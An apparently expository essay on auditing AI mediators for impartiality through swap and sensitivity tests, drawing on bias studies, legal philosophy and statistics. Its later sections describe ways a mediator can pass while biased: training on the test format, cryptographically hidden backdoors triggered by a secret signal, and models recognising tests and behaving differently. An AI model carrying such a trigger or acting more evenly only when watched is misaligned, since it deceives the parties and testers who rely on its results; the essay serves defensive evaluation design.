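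Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make the model more like a human judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They report this in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited.

They later gave GPT-5 a case about a car accident, in which the court had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, says that AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

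But Klerman and Spamann (2022) found no evidence that sympathy affected judges' decisions in the car-accident case, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Their study, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested 61 federal judges, nearly twice as many as the war-crimes experiment. The claim that models follow the law more closely than judges do therefore has more support than the claim that judges follow their sympathies.

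### Is it a virtue to ignore sympathy?

Posner and Saran think GPT-4o's formalism is a weakness. They argue that experienced judges are generally better at judging than law students, so a model that decides like a student probably lacks something that judges have learned. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote Posner and Saran's conclusion that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

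This inference is shaky because judges may be better than students at most of their work but worse at disregarding a defendant's charm. The war-crimes judges also left sympathy out of their reasons. Whether they did not know it had affected them or preferred not to say so, the losing side had no chance to answer it. Posner explains the omission by arguing that written opinions give an "official story" that differs from how judges actually decide. Models learn law from those opinions, so they may have learned the official story without the judgment behind it.

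A mediator has more room for sympathy than a judge, because precedent does not bind it and the parties may want a settlement that reflects hardship or remorse. If the ferry operator is close to bankruptcy, both companies may prefer a quick payment to a larger one. Such sympathy is still impartial if any operator in the same trouble would receive it. GPT-4o's more serious problem is that it kept ignoring sympathy when told to consider it. If the parties had agreed that hardship should count, a mediator that behaved this way would fail them both, even though it would pass every swap test.

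Newer models respond to such appeals, though often not as the speaker hopes. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had twenty models act as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, the severity of the verdict stayed the same in 68 to 86 per cent of decisions. Fifteen models were harsher on average with the statement than without it. The statements also added factual claims, such as that the victim had attacked with a bottle, so a juror could reasonably have changed its verdict because of those claims rather than the emotion.

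### Checking that a relevant fact counts

A valid swap leaves each role's relevant facts unchanged, so a mediator can pass even if it ignores those facts along with the names. The same is true of a framing swap. Every swap test therefore also needs a sensitivity test, in which the tester changes a relevant fact and checks that the proposal changes as it should.

The remedy that Basu and Chakraborty propose for framing effects shows why this matters. The model fills in a short form about the case, and a fixed program makes the decision from the form. For seven of the nine models they tried, this reduced the number of decisions that changed after a swap, and for Kimi K2.5 it reduced them from 5.5 per cent to none. (GPT-5.2 got worse, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently.)

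In Basu and Chakraborty's loan example, the program gives 2 points for good credit, 1 for a stable job and 1 for low debt, and approves anyone with at least 2. An applicant with good credit will get the loan even with an unstable job and heavy debts. A lender might want that rule, but a program can also become steadier by leaving out facts that ought to count. Basu and Chakraborty never changed a relevant fact, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from leaving such facts out.

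In the ferry dispute, for example, the contract sets a discount of 1 per cent for each week of delay that the shipyard causes, and the ferry is ten weeks late. In the first version, the yard caused the whole delay, so the discount should be 10 per cent. In the second, both companies agree that the operator's design change caused six of the ten weeks, so the discount should fall to 4 per cent. The tester runs both versions with a Danish yard and a Greek operator, and again with the companies swapped. Three mediators might propose these discounts.

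| Mediator | Danish yard, no design change | Greek yard, no design change | Danish yard, design change | Greek yard, design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Responsive | 10% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Uneven | 10% | 10% | 4% | 8% |

The fixed mediator passes both swaps but fails the sensitivity test. The uneven one is harder to detect. A tester who swapped the companies only in the version without the design change would find no identity effect, and one who added the design change only for the Danish yard would see the discount fall by the right amount. The fault appears only in the last column, where the design change lowers the discount by 6 points for a Danish yard and 2 for a Greek one, so the tester has to run all four combinations.

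The discount may fall because the mediator is reacting to the words "design change" and not to the delay. To check this, the tester can add a version in which the operator changed the colour of the seats, which caused no delay. The discount should then stay at 10 per cent. In another version, the design change causes three weeks of delay instead of six, and the discount should be 7 per cent. A mediator that halves the discount whenever the operator has changed anything would propose 5 per cent in both versions.

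In most disputes, the contract does not specify a rate. If the parties agree only that the operator's design change should lower the discount, the tester can check whether the discount falls but not whether it falls by the right amount. The tester also has to repeat the sensitivity test after every attempt to remove bias. For instance, an instruction to "treat both companies exactly alike" might close the gap in the last column by turning the uneven mediator into the fixed one.

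### A record that matters to one clause

Some facts should change one part of a settlement but not another. In criminal cases, for example, judges must consider a defendant's background at sentencing, even though it may have no bearing on whether the defendant committed the crime, according to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

A party's record of compliance raises the same difficulty. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, are negotiating how many audits a year each will accept and how many chips each may use for training. With no history in the prompt, the mediator proposes 4 audits and a limit of 100,000 chips for each. The tester then adds that B failed to report a large training run under an earlier agreement, and the mediator changes its proposal for B to 10 audits and 80,000 chips.

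A sensitivity test should find the extra audits, just as it should find the extra visits to the state that had hidden chemical plants. The lower chip limit could mean that B's record has biased the mediator against it on everything. But it could also be a safety margin, since a developer that hid one training run may be hiding chips too. The tester can't tell which from the numbers, so the parties have to say beforehand which clauses the record may affect. If they disagree about that, the disagreement also needs to be mediated.

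Trade-offs between clauses also complicate the test. A mediator might offer B a limit of 110,000 chips in return for accepting more audits. The limit would then change even though the record has no direct bearing on it, and the mediator would have done nothing wrong. To rule this out, the tester can fix the audits at 10 in both versions and ask only for the chip limit. If B still gets a lower limit when the prompt mentions the violation, the record is affecting the limit directly.

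The tester should then give the violation to A instead. If B's violation adds 6 audits and the same violation by A adds 2, the mediator is treating the developers unequally. A swap test without the violation would not have shown this, because the mediator proposed 4 audits for each developer when neither had a record.

The description of the violation also has to be the same for both developers. Changing "B failed to report a training run" to "B concealed a training run" changes more than the framing, because it adds an accusation of intent, which is relevant to how many audits B should accept. The source of the claim has to stay the same too, because a finding by independent auditors is better evidence than a complaint from A.

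## What symmetric outputs prove

Suppose an AI mediator handles 300 fishing disputes twice each, with the parties exchanged the second time, and gives each role the same verdict in both versions every time. The company that sells it then advertises it as impartial. That claim follows from the result only if five other things are true:

1. The swaps were valid.
2. The tested disputes represent the ones the mediator will handle.
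3. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.
4. The tester measured every way in which a mediator can favour a side.
5. Treating exchanged parties alike is all that impartiality requires.

The arguments about these premises come mostly from philosophy and legal theory, and none come from mediation. The one experiment described in detail below is about career advice.

### A false pass

An invalid swap can make a biased model look fair, though testers usually worry that it will make a fair model look biased. In the dispute over chemical plants, one state has hidden plants before, and that record stays with its name after the swap. An impartial mediator might propose 12 inspection visits a year for that state and 4 for the other. A mediator that proposes 4 for both looks symmetric even though it has ignored the first state's record.

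*Concept, Principle, and Norm*, a philosophical paper on equality before the law, describes a court with the same fault in a case called "One Size Fits All". The court gives every offender the same prison sentence. If only some of them planned their crimes, and planned crimes deserve longer sentences, the court has treated unlike cases alike.

A tester can answer that the parties agreed beforehand which facts count, and that both versions included all of them. That is a good answer for invented countries, but with real ones the model may not treat the stipulated facts as true. A perfectly even result between two very different states therefore needs as much checking as a lopsided one.

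### The disputes outside the test

Suppose that 285 of the 300 disputes were about quotas and only 15 were about who owns the waters. If swapping the parties changed no verdicts in the 300 pairs, the tester can put the overall rate of changed verdicts below about 1 per cent. But 15 unchanged pairs are consistent with a rate of up to 18 per cent in ownership disputes (0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05). If half of the mediator's real cases concern ownership, those disputes alone could produce changed verdicts in 9 per cent of all its cases. This risk is realistic because the models that Abboud and colleagues tested treated some pairs of countries much less evenly than others.

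The parties can avoid the sampling problem by testing their own dispute. Before the talks begin, a tester swaps the parties' names throughout the actual documents and compares the mediator's proposals. But a real file on a shared river is full of dams, treaties and rainfall figures that belong to only one country. Disputes that allow valid swaps therefore tend to be less realistic. It is sensible to test both invented and real disputes and see whether the results agree.

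Even if the test uses the right disputes, the mediator may behave differently in use. Klem and Peters found that models behaved differently on their public websites than through their programming interfaces. Developers also update their models, and some models may recognise a test and behave better during it.

The length of the test also matters. Suppose each message from the mediator shifts the likely settlement toward X by 0.2 units of quota, too little for the tester to notice in one message. If the shifts add up, the likely settlement will have moved 8 units toward X after forty messages, and a test that stopped at the first proposal will have missed nearly all of that shift.

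Operators can reduce this uncertainty by replaying real sessions. With the parties' permission, a tester cuts off a saved transcript partway through, swaps the parties' names, and has the mediator write the next message. This shows how the finished product responds to what real parties write, but not how they would have answered a different message. The tester therefore also needs to run complete mediations with simulated parties to find a bias that builds up slowly.

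### Equal terms and unequal treatment

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, a career-advice audit by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, shows how much a result depends on what the tester measures. Neither model refused any of its 240 requests, so a tester who recorded only refusals would have reported equal treatment across all eight identities.

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also counted uses of 18 cautious expressions, such as "might" and "it depends", along with polite and discouraging phrases, and used a program called VADER to score how positive each answer sounded. GPT-4's average for cautious expressions was 0.73 for younger US-born men and 0.40 for older US-born women. The Llama model's answers to older immigrant women scored lower for positivity (0.55) than its answers to younger immigrant men (0.75).

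The differences in caution are smaller than they may sound. The paper describes its caution figures as rates per 100 words, but every average is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests they are counts averaged over 30 answers. If so, GPT-4 used 22 cautious expressions in about 4,600 words of advice to the younger men and 12 in about 4,500 words to the older women.

A mediator could treat X and Y differently while proposing identical terms. It might give the holder 60 units in both versions, but tell X that it "should accept" and Y that it "might consider accepting". It could also ask Y for proof more often, or leave Y's main complaint until the end of the session. A tester can't list every such difference in advance.

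One way around this is to compare the settlements that simulated parties reach in complete mediations. Any favouritism that affects the terms should then appear in the settlements, even if the tester didn't anticipate it. But simulated parties may not react to a discouraging tone as people would, and a real party may resent brusque treatment even if it doesn't make their settlement worse.

Another way is to look for any difference between the transcripts. The tester hides the names in 200 of them, half with X as the holder and half with Y, and asks a reader to guess which state was the holder in each one. Someone who guesses blindly will get about 100 right, and will get 115 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. A score that high is good evidence that the mediator wrote differently to the two states, provided the tester has also hidden place names and other clues. It doesn't show which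 state benefited. A score near 100 is reassuring only if the reader was good at spotting differences, which the tester can check by planting some.

### Five mediators that pass

If impartiality means only never favouring a party because of who it is, the last premise is nearly true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes impartiality in negative terms, as a choice in which some property of the individuals has no influence, and notes that impartiality in this broad sense need have nothing to do with morality. But a party told that a mediator is impartial will probably expect it to take the party's case seriously. The parties in the quota dispute should not want any of the following five mediators, even though none has an identity effect there.

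**The coin-tosser** gives all 100 units to whichever state wins a toss. Each state wins half the time in either role, so the mediator passes the swap test once the tester has averaged enough runs. *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991) discusses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a parent with one dose of medicine and two sick children, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable. A parent who tosses a coin gives the children equal chances but does not show equal concern for them. The coin-tossing mediator likewise ignores everything the parties have told it. A sensitivity test would reveal this, because if the tester adds a treaty that awards the holder 60 units, the holder's average will stay at 50 when it should rise to 60. Tossing a coin is sometimes fair, for instance when two parties have equally strong claims to something that can't be divided.

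**The difference-splitter** proposes the midpoint of the opening demands. If the holder demands 70 units and the claimant demands 50, which would leave the holder 50, the mediator proposes 60 for the holder. If the holder had demanded 90, the mediator would have proposed 70. A swap moves the inflated demand to the other state along with the role, so the result looks symmetric. But in real disputes, a state whose diplomats habitually open high will do better every time. A tester can find this fault by raising one side's demand without changing the facts, which should leave the proposal unchanged.

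**The refuser** declines every dispute. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a system that recommends rejecting every applicant to a college. It treats similar applicants similarly because it treats everyone the same, but applicants who would have succeeded can still complain that it is unfair. Refusing to mediate also favors the holder, who keeps fishing while the claimant goes without. A tester who scores only the proposals will miss this large advantage to one role. The remedy is to report the refusal rate and work out what each party gets without a settlement.

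**The holder's friend** gives 90 units to whichever state has the quota now. Some advantage for the holder may be justified, so the tester removes the possible justifications one at a time. In the last version, both states have fished there equally long, both have looked after the stock, and an official chose the holder by lot last month. If the holder still gets 90 units, the mediator is favoring it just for having the quota.

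**The rule-follower** proposes that no boat longer than 24 metres may fish. All of X's boats are shorter than that and all of Y's are longer. When the tester swaps the states, X gets the long boats and the limit burdens X instead. The mediator passes the test, although in reality Y always has the long boats. Waldron gives the similar example of a police department's minimum height for officers, which applies to men and women alike but excludes a larger share of women.

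It is harder to tell whether this mediator is partial. The limit may be the best way to protect the fish, in which case Y has little to complain about. Or the developer may have taught the model this rule because it suits X, in which case the mediator is partial in a way the swap cannot reveal. The tester can state in both versions that boat length makes no difference to the stock. If the mediator still proposes the limit, the limit needs some other justification. The tester can also take a list of real disputes, unswapped, and count how often the mediator's usual rules benefit X.

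### The standard behind "treat like cases alike"

These mediators all obey the principle that like cases should be treated alike, at least as the tester has defined "like". Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that this principle has no content of its own. *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (Burton, 1982) sets out the argument. "Like" must mean alike in some respect that matters morally. If it meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in any respect at all, the principle would require treating everybody the same. But we need a standard for how people should be treated to say which respects matter. Once we have that standard, we can apply it to each person directly, and the instruction to treat like people alike adds nothing.

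In a swap test, the standard of impartiality depends on what the tester decides to exchange. If the long boats stay with Y, an impartial mediator may propose different terms in the two versions, but if the boats move with the role, it should propose the same terms. The same mediator can therefore pass or fail depending on the tester's decision.

Computer scientists have the same problem with "individual fairness", which requires a program to treat similar people similarly. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that this requires an agreed measure of similarity, and that defining one already means solving a hard fairness problem. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), people hold different theories of what makes two individuals similar, and academic papers often understate this disagreement. Fleisher concludes that defining fairness as similar treatment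 is circular.

Westen thought that lawyers and philosophers should stop using the language of equality altogether. Burton replied that by the same argument they should give up rules too. The American constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, but those words don't determine whether hanging an effigy of the governor is protected. A court has to decide whether that is more like criticising the governor in a speech or more like hanging the actual governor. Applying the rule therefore depends on judging likeness, which Westen hoped to do without. A mediator faces the same task when a contract allows a discount for "unreasonable" delay, because it has to compare this delay with others.

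*In Defense of Equality* (Chemerinsky, 1983) makes the more modest reply that Westen has shown that equality is insufficient by itself, but not that it is meaningless. This seems right for swap tests. Two states may disagree completely about whether the holder deserves 60 units or 40 and still agree that the answer should not depend on which of them is the holder. If they had a full standard, the tester could check each proposal against it without swapping the parties. Most disputes come to mediation because the parties have no such standard, which is why the comparison is useful to them, though it can't settle the part on which they disagree.

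Waldron, reviewing a later book by Westen, adds that a commitment to equal concern can help people choose between rules. He considers a government with too few gas masks for everyone it rules, including non-citizens. It could give masks to citizens first or to rescue workers first. A non-citizen without a mask gets nothing from the first rule but still benefits from the second, because rescue workers with masks can come to help. Waldron accepts that this may not settle the matter, since there is also a good argument from equal concern for a third rule, giving masks to the most vulnerable first.

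This gives the parties a way to judge the limit on boat length. If the limit protects the fish, Y gets something in return for leaving its boats in harbour. If it only protects the income of X's coastal villages, Y gets nothing and can fairly object, even though the mediator would have proposed the same limit for X's boats.

### When an asymmetric result is not bias

A failed swap test can also mislead. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* describes a court that gives offenders with a certain property sentences 25 per cent longer than other offenders get. The court has done nothing wrong if the property is having planned the crime and planning deserves that much more, but it has done wrong if the property is having particular parents. Nobody can judge the court without knowing what the property is. Similarly, a tester who finds that a mediator gives one state 25 per cent more inspections can't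 judge the mediator until the parties have checked that the swap was valid.

The gap may also be chance. In the career-advice audit, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight identities on four measures for two models, which makes 224 comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone could produce about 11 significant results. They did not correct for this, and they reported the pairs with the largest gaps in positive tone and caution. Of the eight gaps they list, three have *p*-values below 0.05, and the lowest is 0.012. Correcting only for the 28 pairs would lower the threshold to about 0.002. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call the findings exploratory. The audit is a good reason to measure more than refusals, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 treats young men differently.

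Even a real difference between the outputs may not favour anyone. Cautious career advice, for example, is better than confident advice only when the confident advice is wrong. If a mediator tells X to accept an offer but tells Y "you might consider accepting", the softer wording could suggest to Y that the offer is poor, or it could leave Y freer than X to refuse. Before calling the difference favouritism, the tester has to show that one wording leaves a party worse off, for instance by giving each wording to several simulated parties and comparing what they agree to.

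But if the swap was valid, the gap persists over many runs, and one side is worse off because of it, then the mediator favoured a party in that dispute. This holds even if the dispute was atypical or the tester didn't measure everything else the mediator wrote, so a failure requires fewer assumptions than a pass. One well-documented failure refutes the claim that a mediator never favours X over Y, although it is weak evidence of how often the mediator does so.

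### What a tester can claim

The claims below become stronger from first to last, and each needs everything that the earlier ones need.

1. **"We found no identity effect above this size on these disputes."** The tester needs valid swaps, enough runs to give an error bound, and a statement of which outputs the bound covers.
2. **"The same is true of other disputes of this kind."** The tester has to say what kind that is, draw the disputes from it at random or test nearly all of them, and give a separate bound for each important type, such as quotas and ownership.
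3. **"The mediator does not favour X or Y in anything it writes."** This requires scores for questions, summaries and private advice as well as proposals, together with complete mediations and a search for differences that nobody listed in advance.
4. **"The product will treat them alike in use."** The tester has to use the finished product with its real instructions and in the parties' own languages, replay actual sessions, repeat the work after every update, and rule out a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.
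5. **"The mediator is impartial between X and Y."** Both parties have to accept the list of facts that may affect the result. The tester also has to vary who writes to the mediator, who wrote its instructions and whose case comes first, and investigate whether its usual rules were chosen to suit one side.
6. **"The mediator is fair to X and Y."** The proposals also have to respond to relevant facts by the right amount, and the parties need a standard from outside the test, such as a treaty or an agreed principle of division, to say what that amount is.

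## How a symmetric result can be gamed, and how rival parties can guard against it

A mediator that favours one side can still pass a swap test. Its developer can train it on the kind of dispute that testers use. The model may also behave more evenly when it recognises a test, whether or not anybody intended that. A party can push for a model or test disputes that suit it. Most of the evidence comes from hiring and from general safety tests of language models, and none comes from mediation.

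### Training on the format of the test

A developer who expects testers to swap names can train the model on swapped pairs. This is a reasonable way to make a mediator impartial, but the model may end up impartial only on cases that follow the test's format.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. They trained a small model on the pairs where that difference should not matter. One of their methods penalised the model whenever its probabilities for the next word differed between the two prompts. The model then did well on tests with fixed answers, such as yes or no, but its open-ended answers were much less consistent between the two prompts. They began alike but then diverged, and the model added remarks about race or gender.

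Another method worked better. A scoring model rated the answers to both prompts as if they concerned the same person, and training narrowed the gap between the average ratings. LLM judges rated the trained model's open-ended answers the most even. But two proposals can get the same quality rating and still give the holder different amounts of fish, so a mediator trained this way would still need a swap test.

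Some well-known bias tests may be too familiar to be useful. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten frontier models. On two of them, BBQ and BiasAsker, the models nearly always gave the safe answer, "unknown" or "equal". The other eight all found gender bias about occupations. Developers may have trained their models on those two tests, or the purpose of the questions may be obvious.

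Models seem to respond differently when a test's purpose is obvious. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave the same short descriptions of people to eleven open-weight models and to human respondents. The humans rated people from mostly Muslim countries more negatively, while some of the models rated Syrians above Poles or Ukrainians. Yet models trained to follow instructions still showed bias against marginalised groups in tasks that were less explicit about them. A swap test that names two countries in its first line is very explicit, so it may miss this kind of bias.

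Testers can guard against this by using disputes that the developer has never seen, in several formats, including some that reveal the parties gradually. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of its fairness test secret and includes a "canary", a marker that helps show whether the test has entered a model's training data. Secrecy takes ongoing work because testers have to replace each dispute once the developer has seen it.

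### Hiring tests that looked fair until they became realistic

A model can also pass because the test is too simple, even if nobody trained it to pass. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with two earlier hiring tests that varied only the signs of a candidate's race or gender, and added one of four instructions not to discriminate. Each of four open-weight models then chose to interview Black and white candidates at rates that differed by less than about 2 percentage points.

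Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions against bias but added details a real employer would supply, such as Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the careers page's praise of diversity made little difference.

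Small changes had unpredictable effects. When the commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap in the Meta test disappeared. It came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that instruction, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this part.)

The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but neither method found any mention of race or gender as a factor. They also found none when they checked the reasoning for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. Two states that inspected only a mediator's stated reasons could miss such a bias.

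Changing the models internally worked better than instructing them. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks fed the models simple invented texts about people of different races and genders and compared the average activations. The difference between two groups' averages gave them a direction associated with, say, race. While the model read a résumé, they then moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

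*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the activation, *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is how far *v* lies along *u*, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 2 and 6, *b* is 4, and an activation at 5 moves to 4 while keeping everything unrelated to that direction.

This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5, although the directions came from much simpler texts than the résumés. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. Karvonen and Marks could try it only on the four open-weight models, because it requires access to a model's internals. It would also be harder to use in a dispute between states, because removing whatever distinguishes China from Japan in the model might remove information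 about China's treaty status along with any prejudice.

Newer models lean the same way in hiring, though usually by less. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of invented applications for real job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The largest gap between men and women was 5.80 points, in favour of women. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on either measure, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that developers' methods are maturing. But GLM-5.1, another recent model, favoured Black-sounding names by 1.60 points.

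Their prompts named the employer and the city but did not describe the company's culture or tell the model to avoid bias. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in models that offered it. The study therefore does not show whether realistic detail still stops such instructions from working in newer models. In a separate test of four models, Morla and colleagues also found the lowest hiring scores for white men's names, but the differences were less than a third of the ordinary variation between runs.

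A tester can respond by adding detail in stages, from a one-paragraph dispute to a full file with treaties, speeches and press reports, and swapping the parties at each stage. But each added document makes it harder to keep the swap valid.

### Favour that nobody scores

A mediator trained until its proposals are symmetric can still favour one party in other ways, such as the order in which it raises issues. Suppose the talks in the quota dispute also cover patrol boats, which the holder could withdraw in return for fish. When X is the holder, the mediator discusses both issues together. When Y is the holder, it first asks Y to withdraw the boats, and Y agrees without getting anything in return. The mediator proposes 60 units for the holder in both versions, so a tester who scored only the quota would find no identity effect.

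The tester can score complete settlements and avoid telling the developer which other outputs will count. The parties can also fix the agenda themselves or draw the order of issues by lot, so that the mediator doesn't choose it. The drawback is that a good mediator might otherwise start with an easy issue to build trust.

### A bias that waits for a rare condition

Suppose a mediator favours X only in disputes over one strait. If only 1 in 10,000 of the disputes the tester might choose is about that strait, a test of 300 disputes will probably include none of them.

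Testing more disputes would help with an accidental bias of this kind but may not help with a deliberate one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that whoever trains a model can hide a "backdoor" in it, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret signal. The method uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the behaviour, and cryptographers believe that would take an infeasible amount of computing.

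"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that, for some training methods, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone with the complete model and its training data. The paper studies classifiers, and a mediator writes text, but the result still gives a suspicious state good reason not to treat a clean test as proof that the mediator has no backdoor.

A mediator can pass a swap test even when the signal that triggers its bias is present in both versions. If the signal is in the claimant's submission and helps whoever submitted it, exchanging only the states' names leaves it there. Whichever state is named as the claimant then gains, so the results look symmetric.

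The parties can make such a signal harder to use by having a clerk who works for neither state paraphrase both submissions before the mediator reads them. The clerk may lose some nuance or introduce a bias, so each party should approve the paraphrase of its own case. The states can also compare the mediator's proposals with those of a model from an unconnected developer, although two models may disagree even if neither has been rigged.

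### A model that recognises the test

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 89 per cent of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. These models were asked to make the distinction, and they may not consider it unprompted.

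It is hard to tell when a model has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that the activations of six open-weight models distinguished tests from ordinary prompts. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it had noticed the test. The strength of the internal signal also predicted very little about which answers would mention a test.

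Some models undermine a test by frequently saying that they are being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of an outside evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research in January 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model so often said it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites other studies that link such statements to more refusals and higher safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers altered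 the internal signal for this recognition and changed how often a model complied with harmful requests. Because the researchers changed the signal directly, these experiments are better evidence that recognition can affect behaviour, but they did not measure favouritism.

Recognising a test does not necessarily make a model look better. OpenAI points out that a model may recognise a safety test but misjudge which behaviour the test rewards. For instance, a mediator might conclude that the tester wants it to help the weaker state.

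Swap tests are especially easy to recognise because the changes that make a swap valid often make the dispute look artificial. Obvious signs include invented countries, a date in 2045, and a list of facts that the mediator must disregard. With real states, one version may look more artificial than the other. Suppose X really holds the quota, and the mediator normally gives X 64 units as holder but gives Y only 56 in the same role. If the version with Y as holder looks like a test and the mediator therefore proposes an impartial 60, the tester will measure a gap of 4 units instead of 8.

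The tester can ask a separate copy of the model whether each dispute looks like a test, and replace or rewrite any that it identifies. Access to the model's internals allows a stronger check. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that in 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access to counter a model's ability to recognize tests. Developers of closed models would have to give outsiders much more access than ordinary customers get. Altering the activations may also change how the model mediates.

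### A party that chooses the model

A party that knows which role it will have can also benefit from a model that treats both names alike. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer claims to Kleros, a service on which randomly selected members of the public decide disputes. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, written by three people from Kleros and published by Wolters Kluwer, reports how language models judged 99 of these claims. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14.

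Claude Opus 4.8 reached a different verdict from its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in 11 cases, and 10 of those changes favoured the company, Lemon. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1 per cent of the time. The newer version required customers to prove more. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card unused since 2022. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer because Lemon had no authentication evidence. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but decided that the customer had not proved the claim.

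The models judged claims rather than mediating them, and the experiment can't show which verdicts were right. But it shows why a company might want to specify a model in its contracts. A swap test would not reveal the advantage of choosing the model, because that advantage comes from the company's role in the dispute.

The same problem can arise between states. If X knows it will be the holder, it can privately try the dispute on several models and propose the one that gives holders the most. Suppose impartial models differ in how much they give the holder, with a standard deviation of 5 units. If X tries six models, the best one for X will give it about 6 units more than a typical model, on average.

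Choosing the model at random from a list that both states accept prevents this, although each state gives up the chance to pick its favourite. The writers from Kleros also recommend disclosing the exact version, letting parties challenge it, and using a panel of different models. Kleros sells decisions by panel, so it has an interest in the last idea. A panel averages out only the leanings its members don't share. ChatGPT ruled for Lemon in 97 per cent of cases and Opus 4.7 in 86 per cent, so a panel of the two would have ruled much the same way.

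### A joint test for two states

Suppose X and Y want an AI mediator for their quota dispute, and each suspects the other may have influenced its developer. They could run the test together.

The rival parties would first agree on which facts may affect the result and what counts as a pass. They might require the 95 per cent confidence interval for the identity effect to lie within 3 units of zero, with separate limits for each kind of dispute and for refusals. Agreeing in advance prevents the disappointed side from deciding afterwards that a gap of 1 unit is too large. The test must be large, however. If the gap between single runs has a standard deviation of 10 units, an impartial mediator will almost always pass with 300 disputes but will fail about 30 per cent of the time with 100.

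Each state then writes 150 disputes in secret, so that neither can fill the test with disputes that suit it and the developer can't train on them. To commit to its disputes, each state gives the other a cryptographic fingerprint of its file, a short code calculated from the text. Any change to the file would change the code, so neither state can replace a dispute after seeing how the mediator handles it. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the code if the file contains enough random characters. Morla and colleagues publish a commitment to the secret part of AgentFairBench so that a third party can audit that part without seeing it.

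Secrecy also lets a state submit invalid swaps, on which an impartial mediator would appear to fail. To guard against this, each state could strike out up to 30 of the other's disputes after both files are opened and before the mediator sees any of them. Reading the disputes will also tell each state what the other is worried about, such as a reef that is the subject of forty disputes.

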